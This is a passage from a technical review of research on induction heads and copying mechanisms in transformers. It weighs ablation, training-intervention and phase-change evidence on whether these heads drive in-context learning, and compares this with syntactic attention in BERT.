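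The drop in heads is good evidence that the module took over part of the copying, but the count is an imperfect measure of how much. It depends on the cutoff of 0.3, and the backbones with the module usually concentrated induction in one sharp head, which may do as much as several weak ones. Godey and Artzi didn't report switching off the module in a trained model to see how much copying remained, or removing the four surviving heads. Those heads may do something the module can't, such as passing what they retrieve to later layers.

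Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, give another reason not to rely on head counts. They mixed short sequences of repeated random tokens into the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. This reliably increased induction activity but didn't consistently improve few-shot accuracy. Removing the strongest induction heads did the most relative damage to models trained only on natural text, even though these had less induction activity. So a model with fewer induction heads doesn't necessarily depend on them less.

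Evidence also suggests that ordinary transformers don't learn all the induction they could use. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes hard-wired induction heads, which are layers with a fixed attention pattern that finds earlier matches of the last one, two or three tokens and attends to whatever came next. Replacing two layers of a 340-million-parameter transformer with these lowered perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82, a 0.07-nat drop in loss, with about the same number of parameters. The replacement should have helped little if training had already produced equally good induction heads.

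### Better copying or a better training signal?

A continuous cache also copies from the text, but it did nothing for these models. Godey and Artzi added one to each ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model and tuned it on separate documents. The best weight for the cache was at most 0.002:

| Backbone | Perplexity, ordinary model | With a tuned cache | With the copy module |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
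| Full attention | 9.17 | 9.17 | 9.06 |
| Hybrid | 9.20 | 9.20 | 9.06 |
| Sliding window | 9.65 | 9.63 | 9.24 |

Zhong, Lei and Chen (2022), in *Training Language Models with Memory Augmentation*, lowered a smaller transformer's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 18.70 to 18.26 by adding a cache at test time, and to 17.76 by training the model and cache together. Both results suggest that the copying mechanism helps largely through its effect on training.

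Godey and Artzi attribute most of it to the gradient, the signal that tells each weight how to change. Their 135-million-parameter model has 49,152 logits, but its final vector has only 576 entries, so most of the signal's possible directions can't pass from the logits into the backbone. In an earlier paper, *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), they estimated that 95–99% of the signal's size is lost at this point. The pointer scores positions, which are far fewer than vocabulary entries, so it gives the signal a second path that loses less, preserving up to 85% early in a text.

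They tested this in two ways. First, they kept the module but blocked its gradient from reaching the backbone. The improvement in loss fell from 0.031 to 0.008 nats. But blocking the gradient also stops the backbone from learning to make good keys for the pointer, such as a key at "Blick" that contains "Zor". The module then copies less well, so the result fits either explanation.

The second test used models that read single bytes. These have only 257 possible symbols, fewer than the 576 entries of the final vector, so the output layer loses nothing. The model with the module ended with a loss of 0.6918 nats per byte, compared with 0.6908 for the model without it. The pointer was still active, with an average weight of 0.11, slightly more than in the token-level model. This result is the best evidence that copying alone doesn't explain the gain. However, these models could see only 2,048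 bytes, or about 500 tokens, which leaves fewer distant repetitions to exploit.

Two months before the copy-paste paper, Murugan (2026) disputed the theory behind this explanation in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* Murugan argued that the part of the signal that doesn't reach the backbone still trains the output layer. Murugan also objected to one of the main demonstrations, an artificial language in which each text repeats a single random symbol. A 64-token text counts as 64 examples there, although it contains only one distinct symbol. With a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, the original experiment provided about five independent texts per symbol, which may be too few to learn from. Murugan's own models had at most 2.26 million parameters, so they don't show what happens in large ones.

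Godey and Artzi tested the copy module on the same artificial language. With 512,000 symbols, the ordinary model reached 34% accuracy, while the model with the module solved the task. This doesn't show that the gradient path caused the improvement, because a pointer can repeat any symbol without having learned anything about it.

The character-level results of Zhong and colleagues also fit poorly with the gradient explanation. Their model had 512 dimensions, probably more than the number of characters it could choose from, so the output layer should have lost little or none of the gradient. Training with a cache still lowered the model's loss from 1.16 to 1.12 bits per character. The model was small and processed only 512 characters at a time, and a cache matches contexts instead of pointing at tokens, so the two experiments aren't direct replications of each other. But their results conflict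 on whether a trained copying mechanism can help when there is no bottleneck.

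## The claim that induction heads produce in-context learning

The boldest claim of the 2022 paper is that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. Later tests support a large role for these heads when in-context learning means that loss falls at later tokens in the context, but the results are much weaker and more mixed when it means few-shot accuracy.

### The hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads might be the mechanism for the majority of in-context learning in large transformers, with other mechanisms possibly accounting for the rest. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect. They defined in-context learning as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. They chose these positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices gave similar results.

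The hypothesis also covers more than exact copying. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models, heads with the same or a similar mechanism follow a fuzzy version of the rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B. For example, if a text contains the English phrase "the cat" and an unfinished French translation ending in "le", a fuzzy induction head could match "le" to "the", attend to "cat" and make "chat" more likely. The hypothesis would be unlikely to be true without the fuzzy version, because much of what models do with a prompt isn't repetition.

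Some of this, including matching contexts by similarity, had precedents in the pointer and cache papers, although those models returned the stored word unchanged. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that translation models often attend to the word they are about to translate, which is similar to what their fuzzy heads do. But no copy or cache paper had claimed that a single kind of learned head accounts for most of a general language model's in-context learning, or that the heads that copy random tokens also translate and classify.

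### Smeared keys

The evidence came from 34 decoder-only transformers, ranging from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in the same short period of training in which the loss-based score jumped. That is only a correlation, so the researchers also changed the architecture to see whether in-context learning would change with it.

Olsson and colleagues used "smeared keys" to give even a one-layer transformer what an induction head needs, a key that depends on the previous token. For each head h, they replaced the key at position j with a blend of that key and the previous one:

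$$\tilde k_j^h=\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right)k_{j-1}^h$$

The number α^h is learned, and the sigmoid σ keeps the blending weight between 0 and 1. In "Zor Blick met Ann. Zor", if σ(α^h) is close to 0, the key at "Blick" is almost entirely the key of "Zor". The query at the final "Zor" can then match that key without relying on an earlier layer.

With smeared keys, a one-layer model developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and a two-layer model developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the poor performance of one-layer models, because a second layer adds many abilities besides induction, while the smeared key adds only access to the previous token's key. The researchers tried it only in models with one or two layers. They concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning,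 and acknowledged that larger models could have other mechanisms as well.

### Removing heads from small models

The strongest evidence comes from over 50,000 ablations. Olsson and colleagues ran each small model once and saved its attention patterns. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing the other heads to reuse their saved patterns. They did this for every head at many points in training, using 10,000 texts of 512 tokens.

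The test freezes the attention patterns, so it measures the information that a head moves but not its contribution to matching in later heads. If the researchers remove a previous-token head, for example, the induction head still attends to the right place, because its pattern comes from the first run.

In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the loss-based in-context learning came from induction heads. This result is easy to interpret because, apart from a rescaling, these models' logits are a sum of contributions from the attention heads plus a term that depends only on the current token, not on earlier text. In-context learning therefore has to come from the heads.

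MLP layers make it harder to judge a head's importance by removing it. For example, an MLP layer might use the outputs of two heads but work reasonably well with one, so removing either head alone would make it look unimportant. The results for small models with MLPs were also less consistent. In a six-layer model, removing one of the induction heads had the opposite effect on the in-context learning score, which the researchers couldn't explain.

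They did no ablations in their full-scale models, because the computation required grows faster than model size. A larger model has more heads to remove, and each test run also takes more computation. They estimate that the computation for a full set of ablations grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger needs about ten thousand times as much.

### Heads that translate and match patterns

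For the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues instead looked for heads that pass the behavioural test for induction and also do something more abstract. They described three heads:

| What the head does on ordinary text | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copies repeated names, phrases and sentences | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Helps translate between English, French and German | 0.20 | 0.85 |
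| Matches patterns in labelled examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The translation head's attention moves through the earlier sentence roughly in order, jumping where the two languages order their words differently. The head often doesn't raise the logit of the translated word directly, which fits its low copying score. The researchers guessed that later layers process its output further.

The third head was tested on made-up lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the label depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier labels from the correct category, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the four categories. It often ignored lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to a different category, so exact prefix matching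 can't explain what it does.

These examples show that the same head can copy random tokens and do something more abstract. They don't show how common such heads are, because the researchers chose three of the model's 1,600 heads to illustrate their point.

### How the researchers graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence separately for a weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and a stronger one, that they contribute most of it:

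| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

A rating of "medium" may be generous for the majority claim in large models. The evidence is the coincidence in timing, with only 14 or 15 saved versions of each large model, and the similarity between small and large models on the same measurements. Olsson and colleagues themselves gave a good alternative explanation, which is that models may learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction is only one result. Larger models have more heads to spare for other combinations, which could together matter more than induction heads.

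Olsson and colleagues also discussed earlier findings that fit poorly with the hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas had found in some experiments that deleting every word except the nouns from the context improved the loss, even though this destroys many of the sequences that an induction head would continue. The improvement appeared only when they retrained the model on the altered text, and the differences were small, so Olsson and colleagues didn't consider it strong evidence against the hypothesis.

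### Ablation in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ran the missing ablations on larger models, but measured few-shot accuracy instead of loss. They used Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3% by replacing each head's output with its average over other text. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

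Their main tasks used meaningless labels, so the models had to learn what the labels meant from the prompt. In one task, four letters that repeat a pair, such as "X H X H", had the label "Foo", and random letters had "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The prompt for "mango shark" would never include "mango monkey", so the models couldn't succeed by finding a nearly identical example.

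The researchers also tried a more selective intervention. They left the heads in place and blocked attention from each token to the tokens that had followed others of the same category. A fruit, for example, could no longer attend to the animals that had come after earlier fruits. The table shows accuracy in per cent with ten examples in the prompt, or 20 for the tasks with four labels:

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Pattern blocked in top 3% |
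| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 58.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 55.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 | 45.2 |
| InternLM2, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 | 61.2 |
| InternLM2, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 73.1 | 37.4 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama lowered its accuracy on repeated letters from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. For judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% of heads from Llama cut this improvement by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On film-review sentiment, the examples no longer helped. For hate-speech detection, however, there was no clear difference in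 Llama between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

This is good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores matter for few-shot learning in models of this size, but weaker evidence that they matter because they copy. The blocking experiment stops the final colon from attending to the labels after earlier colons. A head that uses those labels to identify the task would also lose its input, even if it never copies a label into the answer.

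### Function-vector heads

In 2023, two groups, one led by Eric Todd and the other by Roee Hendel, found that some attention heads are of that second kind and carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. If researchers extract this vector from prompts with examples of, say, antonyms and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model still tends to produce antonyms.

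Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they first recorded each head's average output on prompts for a given task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompt's examples, which made the examples useless, and replaced one head's output with its recorded average. The head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer y:

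$$S_{\text{FV}}(h)=P\left(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ h:=\bar h_{\text{task}}\right)-P\left(y\mid \text{shuffled prompt}\right)$$

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly separate. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores are related. The typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction, so an experiment that removes the heads with the highest induction scores can also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

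Yin and Steinhardt first removed heads from models and tested them on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Removing function-vector heads lowered it even more, especially in larger models. They then repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot.

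Yin and Steinhardt concluded that function-vector heads are the main drivers of few-shot learning. They attributed part of the disagreement with earlier work to model size, because induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally in their smallest model. They wrongly described the 2022 study as covering only models with one to three layers, though its ablations were limited to small models.

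The correction for overlap makes the result convincing for heads that do induction and little else, but the result is less decisive against the fuzzy version of the hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues expected the most interesting heads to pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. Some heads with high scores on both measures could be such heads, and because the correction protects them from removal, the experiment does not test them as induction heads. Whether the result counts against the 2022 hypothesis depends partly on whether these heads are induction heads with an extra ability or function-vector heads that can also copy.

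### Token-level and concept-level copying

Another result suggests that fuzzy copying uses different heads from exact copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht et al., 2025) distinguishes ordinary induction heads, which copy tokens, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or expressions as units of meaning. According to a summary in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht et al., 2025), the concept-level circuits matter more than the ordinary ones for fuzzy copying tasks such as translation.

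This supports the idea that models complete patterns by similarity, but counts against the idea that the heads responsible are mainly the ones that copy random tokens. The translation head from 2022 could fit either account. Given its low copying score, it may have been closer to a concept head that can also match exact tokens.

### Training without repeated phrases

Ablation shows what a trained model uses, but induction heads could also help a model learn other mechanisms during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and they never saw a change in the other direction. They speculated that induction might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

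Şahin and colleagues tested this by taking away the reward for induction. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 40 billion tokens. For one of them, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. The set of positions they left out is

$$\mathcal M=\{\,j:\ (x_{i-1},x_i)=(x_{j-1},x_j)\ \text{for some } i<j\,\}$$

The Hapax method excludes tokens from the loss if induction could have predicted them. In "Zor Blick met Ann. Zor Blick", the second "Blick" is excluded, although the model can still see it. The second "Zor" stays in the loss because induction couldn't have predicted it. The method removed 31.7% of all tokens from the loss. Its name comes from *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

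The Hapax training method doesn't reward correct induction, but it still penalizes incorrect induction. If "Zor Blick" appears early in a text and "Zor Quill" appears later, "Quill" stays in the loss, so a model that predicted "Blick" is penalized. This imbalance may explain why six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the Hapax model made the correct repetition less likely.

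Accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. The Hapax model also did worse on 23 of the 24 few-shot tasks with a significant difference in which the answer has to be picked out of the input. For tasks that call for an answer of the model's own, such as naming a country's capital, the results were mixed. The Hapax model was better on 13 of the 21 that showed a significant difference. These are some of the largest changes, as accuracy in per cent with five examples:

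| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capitalise a word's first letter | 38.5 | 68.6 |
| Present tense to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Capitalise a whole word | 79.1 | 62.2 |
| Person to musical instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 |
| Topic of a news story | 34.5 | 7.4 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 64.1 | 15.8 |

The Hapax model did very badly on tasks with few possible answers, such as sentiment, where the correct label has usually appeared in an earlier example and a model can copy it. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples that didn't contain the correct answer, the Hapax model did better on 24 of 25 tasks. That comparison probably favours it too much, because if there are only two labels, leaving out the correct one means that every example shows the wrong one, and a model that tends to copy will tend to answer wrongly.

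A model can learn to name capitals and form past tenses from examples even when training discourages exact copying, and it sometimes learns these tasks better. Literal induction is therefore probably not a prerequisite for such abilities. But the experiment didn't eliminate induction heads. One head still had a prefix-matching score close to 100%, and the ten highest scores averaged 40%, compared with 61% in the ordinary model.

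The method also does little to suppress fuzzy induction, since it excludes only exact repetitions. A stricter version also excluded pairs of similar tokens, which removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. The model trained this way did worse than the ordinary one on 18 of 24 tasks, which could be because it lost fuzzy copying or because it had much less to learn from. It did better than both other models on nearly all the translation tasks. The similarity threshold rarely excluded a word and its translation, so those pairs made up a larger share of what the model learned from.

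### Training with extra copying

Sabry and Belz did the opposite by adding snippets of repeated random tokens to the training text. Each snippet had 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. At the start of training, a snippet came before half of the documents on average, and this share fell steadily to zero. They compared the resulting models with ones trained on natural text alone with the same amount of computation.

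The extra training on copying made hardly any difference on 14 standard benchmarks. A billion-parameter model trained on a mixture of ordinary and reversed copies averaged 24.3, compared with 24.2 for one trained on natural text. On 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing an item from a list or capitalising a word, training on natural text gave clearly better results at that size.

They then removed the strongest induction heads in each layer. The table shows the change in few-shot accuracy on the 19 simpler tasks, in per cent of what the model scored before:

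| Parameters | Natural text, induction heads removed | Natural text, random heads removed | Copy snippets, induction heads removed | Copy snippets, random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Sabry and Belz suggest that removal did less damage to the models trained with snippets because those models had developed several heads that can substitute for each other. But the results are noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model improved its accuracy by 17%, so a difference of a few points means little.

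The snippets also took the place of natural text. In the largest models, perplexity on ordinary text was 14.9 with snippets and 14.1 without, so better copying may have improved few-shot performance while having less natural text worsened it. If ordinary training already produces enough induction heads for these tasks, adding more wouldn't help even if the heads were essential.

### How much of the disagreement is about measurement

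Some of these results contradict the 2022 hypothesis only if falling loss and few-shot accuracy measure the same thing. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated their ablations with the loss-based score, the ranking of the two kinds of head changed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In their smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads.

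The Hapax experiment separated the two measures in a different way. As training went on, the Hapax model's loss became higher at the 500th token than at the 50th, so its in-context learning was negative by the 2022 measure. Yet it was better than the ordinary model at naming capitals from examples. When Şahin and colleagues looked only at tokens that induction couldn't have predicted, the Hapax model's loss did fall over the course of the text, by slightly more than the ordinary model's.

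Both results make sense if the loss-based score mostly reflects repetition. Pairs of tokens that have already occurred become more common later in a text, and a model that can copy predicts them well. A mechanism can provide most of that gain but help little with a task whose answer isn't in the prompt. The 2022 hypothesis holds up fairly well on this measure, but the measure covers something narrower than what most people mean by in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt's result also doesn't establish that induction heads provide the *majority* of the gain in large models, only that they matter more than function-vector heads.

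Another weakness of the score is that it can rise when a model gets worse, because it is the difference between two losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0 nats at token 50 and 3.6 at token 500, for a score of 0.4. If removing a head raises these losses to 4.5 and 4.0, the score rises to 0.5 even though the model has become worse at both positions. Olsson and colleagues saw this happen. Removing most of the heads that were *not* induction heads increased the score, probably because some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from the context. If the damaged model can no longer predict them from general knowledge, the context improves its predictions more.

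Crosbie and Shutova and Yin and Steinhardt all measured few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain why their results disagree. One likely reason is that Crosbie and Shutova didn't protect function-vector heads from removal. But this may not fully explain the disagreement, because Crosbie and Shutova found large effects from removing just 1% of heads. In the seven models where the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads don't overlap, protecting function-vector heads makes no difference until more than 2% of heads are removed.

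The tasks probably matter as well. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, the correct label is nearly always in the prompt, often several times, and the model has to find the right example and copy its label. The Hapax model did badly under the same conditions. Running the same tasks while protecting function-vector heads would show how much of the damage comes from losing the ability to copy.

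## The claim of an abrupt change in training, compared with syntactic attention in BERT

The other major claim from 2022 is that induction heads form suddenly during training. The pointer and cache papers make no similar claim, largely because much of the copying mechanism was built into their models before training. The best comparison is a later study of BERT, in which attention to grammar also appeared within a short stretch of training.

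### What changes, and when

Olsson and colleagues found that, in models with more than one layer, loss fell by less than 0.15 nats between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens, the drop had reached about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores jumped over the same period.

The change also shows in the ordinary loss curve, which usually keeps flattening but briefly became steeper in this window. The researchers call this a bump. Since the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, a visible bump means a large share of predictions changed. The researchers also followed 10,000 individual predictions through training and summarised them as a two-dimensional path for each model. The paths turned sharply in the same window, except in one-layer models, which showed none of these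 changes.

"Abrupt" is relative. The window covers about 2,400 weight updates. For the large models, the change came 1–2% of the way through training, but the small models trained on only 10 billion tokens, so 2.5 billion tokens is a quarter of their training. The paper's technical details also give a slightly earlier range for the small models, 1 to 3 billion tokens.

### Confounds

Olsson and colleagues named three reasons for caution about linking the heads to the jump in loss-based in-context learning:

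- They had only 14 or 15 saved versions of each large model, and the number of training steps doubled from one to the next. For most of these models, that puts versions at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside the window. The evidence that the change is sharp comes mainly from the small models, which had 200 saved versions each.
- The heads and the improvement could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine heads across layers.
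- A constant score after the change doesn't mean that the mechanism stays constant. The loss at the 50th token keeps falling during training, so a further drop of 0.4 nats gets harder to achieve and may need additional mechanisms.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also considers whether the training schedule could have triggered the change. The weight decay setting changed only at about 5 billion tokens, too late to have triggered the change in the small models. The learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the small models' window, so the schedule may have affected the exact timing. Small models trained only on books went through the same change.

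The agreement across 34 models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each model had only one training run and all models trained on the same dataset received the same text in the same order. Repeated runs with shuffled data would have shown how much the timing varies.

### Earlier work on abrupt learning

Researchers already knew that neural networks can improve suddenly. Olsson and colleagues cite Brown and colleagues' finding that arithmetic ability can change abruptly with model size, even though the overall loss changes smoothly. They also cite double descent, in which performance worsens and then improves as models get larger, and Jacob Steinhardt's blog post about abrupt changes in general. They considered their result most similar to grokking, described by Alethea Power and colleagues. In grokking, a network jumps from chance to perfect performance on new examples during training.

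Olsson and colleagues claimed their explanation of the abrupt change as new. As far as they knew, no one had previously given a mechanistic account of a phase change in machine learning. The claim is plausible, since none of the work they credit offers such an account. But they describe the circuit that forms without explaining why it forms suddenly.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied attention heads that link grammatically related words. Clark and colleagues and Voita and colleagues had already found such heads in fully trained models. The 2023 paper cites the 2022 paper on induction heads and appeared 18 months after it, so it parallels the earlier result but can't be a precedent for it.

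Chen and colleagues trained BERT from scratch with three random starting points and measured what they call syntactic attention structure. For each word i, a head's guess at its grammatical partner is the word with which it shares the strongest attention in either direction:

$$f(i)=\arg\max_j\,\max(\alpha_{ij},\alpha_{ji})$$

For each grammatical relation, they chose the head that predicted it most accurately. The share of correct predictions over all relations is the unlabeled attachment score, or UAS. They calculated it on 1,000 newspaper documents from the Penn Treebank.

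They located sudden changes with a formula too. For any measure f, the break is the training step t at which the slope increases most:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

If a score goes from 10 to 12 to 35 at three evenly spaced steps, the middle step gets 23 − 2 = 21, the second increase minus the first. The formula gives the sharpest bend even in a gentle curve, so its result alone doesn't show that the change was abrupt.

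BERT's loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, in two stages. First, UAS rose sharply and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Grammatical ability then improved abruptly, as measured by BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

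Each training step used 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens, so the loss drop happened between about 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens. This falls inside the window reported in 2022, but probably by coincidence, because BERT has a different training task and learns only from the 15% of tokens it has to fill in.

Some apparent jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing measures. A model's probability for the right answer may rise smoothly, while its accuracy jumps once that answer becomes the most probable. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with attention weights and probabilities instead of accuracies, and the jumps remained. They also remained when the researchers measured training by how far the weights had moved instead of by the number of steps. The main measures in the 2022 work on induction heads, loss in nats and shares of attention, were already continuous.

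### Suppressing and encouraging the structure

To find out whether BERT needs this structure, Chen and colleagues changed the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BERT}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j)$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests, with scores measured after additional training on each task.

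| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression prevented the sudden gain in grammar, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This seems too strong, because the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50 on BLiMP. The researchers acknowledge that the suppressed model eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar.

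The penalty may also discourage attention to neighbouring words in general, because many grammatically linked words stand next to each other. In the suppressed model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention, which could explain some of the loss in grammatical ability. The overlap between grammatical links and adjacency can also inflate UAS, as it inflated the grammar score of Vig and Belinkov's previous-token head.

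Encouraging syntactic attention helped early in training but made the final model much worse at everything except BLiMP. Suppressing it with a penalty for 3,000 steps improved the loss slightly, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers think that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which appears at about 6,000 steps when they suppress the first and seems to rely on words further away. If they lifted the penalty before then, UAS still jumped, and after a brief suppression the jump was earlier and larger. If they lifted it after the other strategy had developed, UAS never jumped. Lifting it while the other strategy was emerging gave the worst models.

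Comparing finished models would not have revealed the connection between structure and ability. Across 25 public BERT models that differ only in random initialization and data order, UAS did not correlate with either the loss or the BLiMP score.

### The two cases side by side

| | Induction heads | Syntactic attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study | Olsson and colleagues, March 2022 | Chen and colleagues, September 2023 |
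| Model | 34 decoder-only transformers, up to 13 billion parameters | BERT, a masked language model |
| Structure | Heads that attend to what followed the current token last time | Heads that attend to grammatically linked words |
| Measure of structure | Prefix matching on repeated random tokens | UAS on annotated newspaper text |
| Ability that improves | Loss-based in-context learning, in the same window | Grammar on BLiMP, shortly afterwards |
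| Intervention during training | Smeared keys, which make the heads easier to form | A penalty or reward for the attention itself |
| Result | One-layer models gain the ability, and two-layer models gain it earlier | Suppression prevents the jump in grammar, and constant encouragement harms the model |

The smeared-key and BERT interventions complement each other. The smeared-key experiment shows that access to the previous token's key is enough for a large gain in loss-based in-context learning, but nobody in 2022 had trained a model while penalising induction. The BERT study did penalise syntactic attention during training, and the Hapax experiment later came close to doing the same for induction heads.

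The order of events is more informative in BERT, where syntactic attention appears before grammatical ability and is therefore a better candidate for its cause than if both had appeared together. In the 2022 models, the induction heads appear as the loss falls, which is expected because a head that copies repeated text immediately lowers the loss on that text. BLiMP tests grammatical ability, which BERT's syntactic heads support only indirectly.

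The mechanism is much clearer for induction heads. UAS measures where heads attend, but no one showed how BERT uses this attention to judge between "themselves" and "himself". Chen and colleagues also mention that sudden changes may result mainly from poorly chosen training settings and could disappear with better ones. The same could apply to induction heads.

### Why the circuit might form suddenly

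A circuit whose parts are useless on their own can form suddenly even if each part is easy to learn. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model in which three learned quantities have to multiply to a target. With single numbers a, b and c and a target of 1, the loss and the speed at which training changes a are

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad \frac{da}{dt}=bc\,(1-abc)$$

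If all three start at 0.1, the speed is 0.01. When they reach 0.5, it is 0.22, so a long period of little progress ends in rapid improvement. If b and c are already 1, the speed is 1 − a, which starts at 0.9 and falls smoothly as a approaches 1.

To see whether an induction circuit behaves like this, Singh and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small matching task. Each sequence has two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of one of the same characters, which the model has to label. The labels change at random from sequence to sequence, so the model must look up the answer in the sequence itself. For a long time the models chose evenly between the two labels, with 50% accuracy. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

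The researchers divided the circuit into three parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of the label to the output. They then supplied the correct activations for some parts from the start, so that the model had to learn only the rest:

| Supplied from the start | How the rest was learned |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | A sudden change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
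| Only the attention pattern of a previous-token head | A similar sudden change |
| The whole previous-token part | A sharper change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a change of about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token part and copying | Almost smoothly |
| Previous-token part and matching | Smoothly |

The jump disappeared or nearly disappeared only when a single part remained. This is good evidence for the idea behind the toy model. It also shows that copying contributes to the delay, although most earlier work had concentrated on matching. More characters slowed the learning of matching, and more labels slowed the learning of copying. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay induction heads in language models. Their own models had only five labels and nothing else to learn, so the effect may be quite different in models that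 also learn many other skills.

The previous-token part may itself appear suddenly. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, analysed a one-layer network that has to output the previous token at every position. They describe its attention as a mixture of two patterns:

$$G=c_1\frac{\mathbf 1}{L}+c_G\frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}$$

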